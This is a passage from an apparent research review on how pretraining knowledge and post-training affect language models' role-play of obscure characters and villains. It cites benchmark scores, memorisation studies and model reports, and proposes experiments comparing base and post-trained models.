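A detailed profile can make up for what a model doesn't know about a character, so a test of that knowledge has to leave the profile out. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether characters change as their story does, and it withholds the profile in one condition. In one example, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. Harry should refuse if the model is playing him as he was early in the story, but accept if it is playing him as he was later.

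Given only the character's identity and the chapter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.4 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 37.2. Adding a description of how the character had developed up to that point raised these scores to 62.4 and 43.1. Even with the description, the smaller Qwen3-8B scored lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did without it, so knowledge of the character cannot explain the whole difference between them.

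The main test used mostly famous books, but Song and colleagues added two that few people read today, Anthony Trollope's *He Knew He Was Right* and George Gissing's *The Odd Women*. For these two, the description raised scores by 3.8 to 12.5 points over the next-best kind of context, compared with 2.2 to 8.4 for the main set. This is consistent with models knowing less about obscure books. But human readers had not checked the material for these two novels, and both are on Project Gutenberg, so most models have probably trained on them.

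Developers also believe that prior knowledge helps. *Test-Time-Matching* (2025), which describes a prompting method for role-play, notes that responses can be much better if the character appeared in the model's pretraining data. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) lists built-in knowledge of the fictional world among the main goals of a dedicated role-play model. These impressions and design aims are weak evidence.

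### Narrow training text and fiction-specialised models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much of various books language models could reproduce. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model trained largely on synthetic text, reproduced 0.00% of *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, a science fiction novel by Cory Doctorow. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, which were trained on broad web text, reproduced 0.31% and 1.11%.

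This suggests that Phi-4 was trained on less of the novel, or trained on it less often. But the differences are tiny, and a model can learn a book's plot and characters without memorising its sentences. For Junot Díaz's *Drown*, most of the smaller models trained on broader text also scored 0.00%.

Phi-4's low scores on factual questions are also weak evidence of missing knowledge. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft deliberately used post-training to change how the model handled such questions, and the base model had scored higher than the post-trained Qwen 2.5 model of similar size. Neither document tests role-play.

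At the other extreme, some models are trained on extra fiction. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories, released Erato in September 2024. To make Erato, the company continued pretraining the base version of Llama 3 70B on its own dataset for hundreds of billions of tokens, which took more computing power than training its earlier model, Kayra, from scratch. It then fine-tuned the model on stories.

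Comparing Erato with Llama 3 70B on obscure characters would be very informative, but NovelAI's description gives no benchmark scores. In an anniversary post, NovelAI (2024) wrote that the arrival of Llama 3 70B had led it to shift its focus from its in-house models. In 2025 it also began offering GLM-4.6, the general-purpose model that came first in Yi and colleagues' villain ranking. These choices are at most a weak hint that broad pretraining matters more for fiction than specialisation does, because cost could equally explain both decisions.

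### Two predictions

If a filter has removed knowledge of fictional worlds, models should play obscure characters badly even when allowed to be villainous. They should do worst when they aren't given a character profile, and should fail with kind characters as much as cruel ones. Existing studies barely test this. Jun and colleagues found no advantage for known characters, but they gave the models detailed profiles, which would have hidden one. The results for little-read novels weakly support the prediction.

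If post-training is the cause, base models should show a smaller gap between their scores on heroes and villains. Villain scores alone are not enough for the comparison, because base models follow acting instructions poorly and may score badly on both. Existing results favour this explanation, since the gap widened during Olmo's post-training and a change in word choice recovered much of the lost villainy. The explanation also fits the persona-selection hypothesis, under which post-training makes other characters less likely without erasing them, and the loss of variety that Li, Zhu and colleagues found in post-trained models' stories. But these studies did not score a base model on villains.

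*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a format that would make this possible. The base model receives a plain transcript ending with the next speaker's name, and its post-trained version receives an instruction to continue as that speaker. The study simulates human users, but the format would also work for scenes from novels. Olmo's base model is public, so researchers could run Jun and colleagues' scenes on it. A gap well below 4.5 points would suggest that even the first stage of post-training makes villains harder to play. A gap of about the same size would suggest that the cause is the pretraining text or the test itself.
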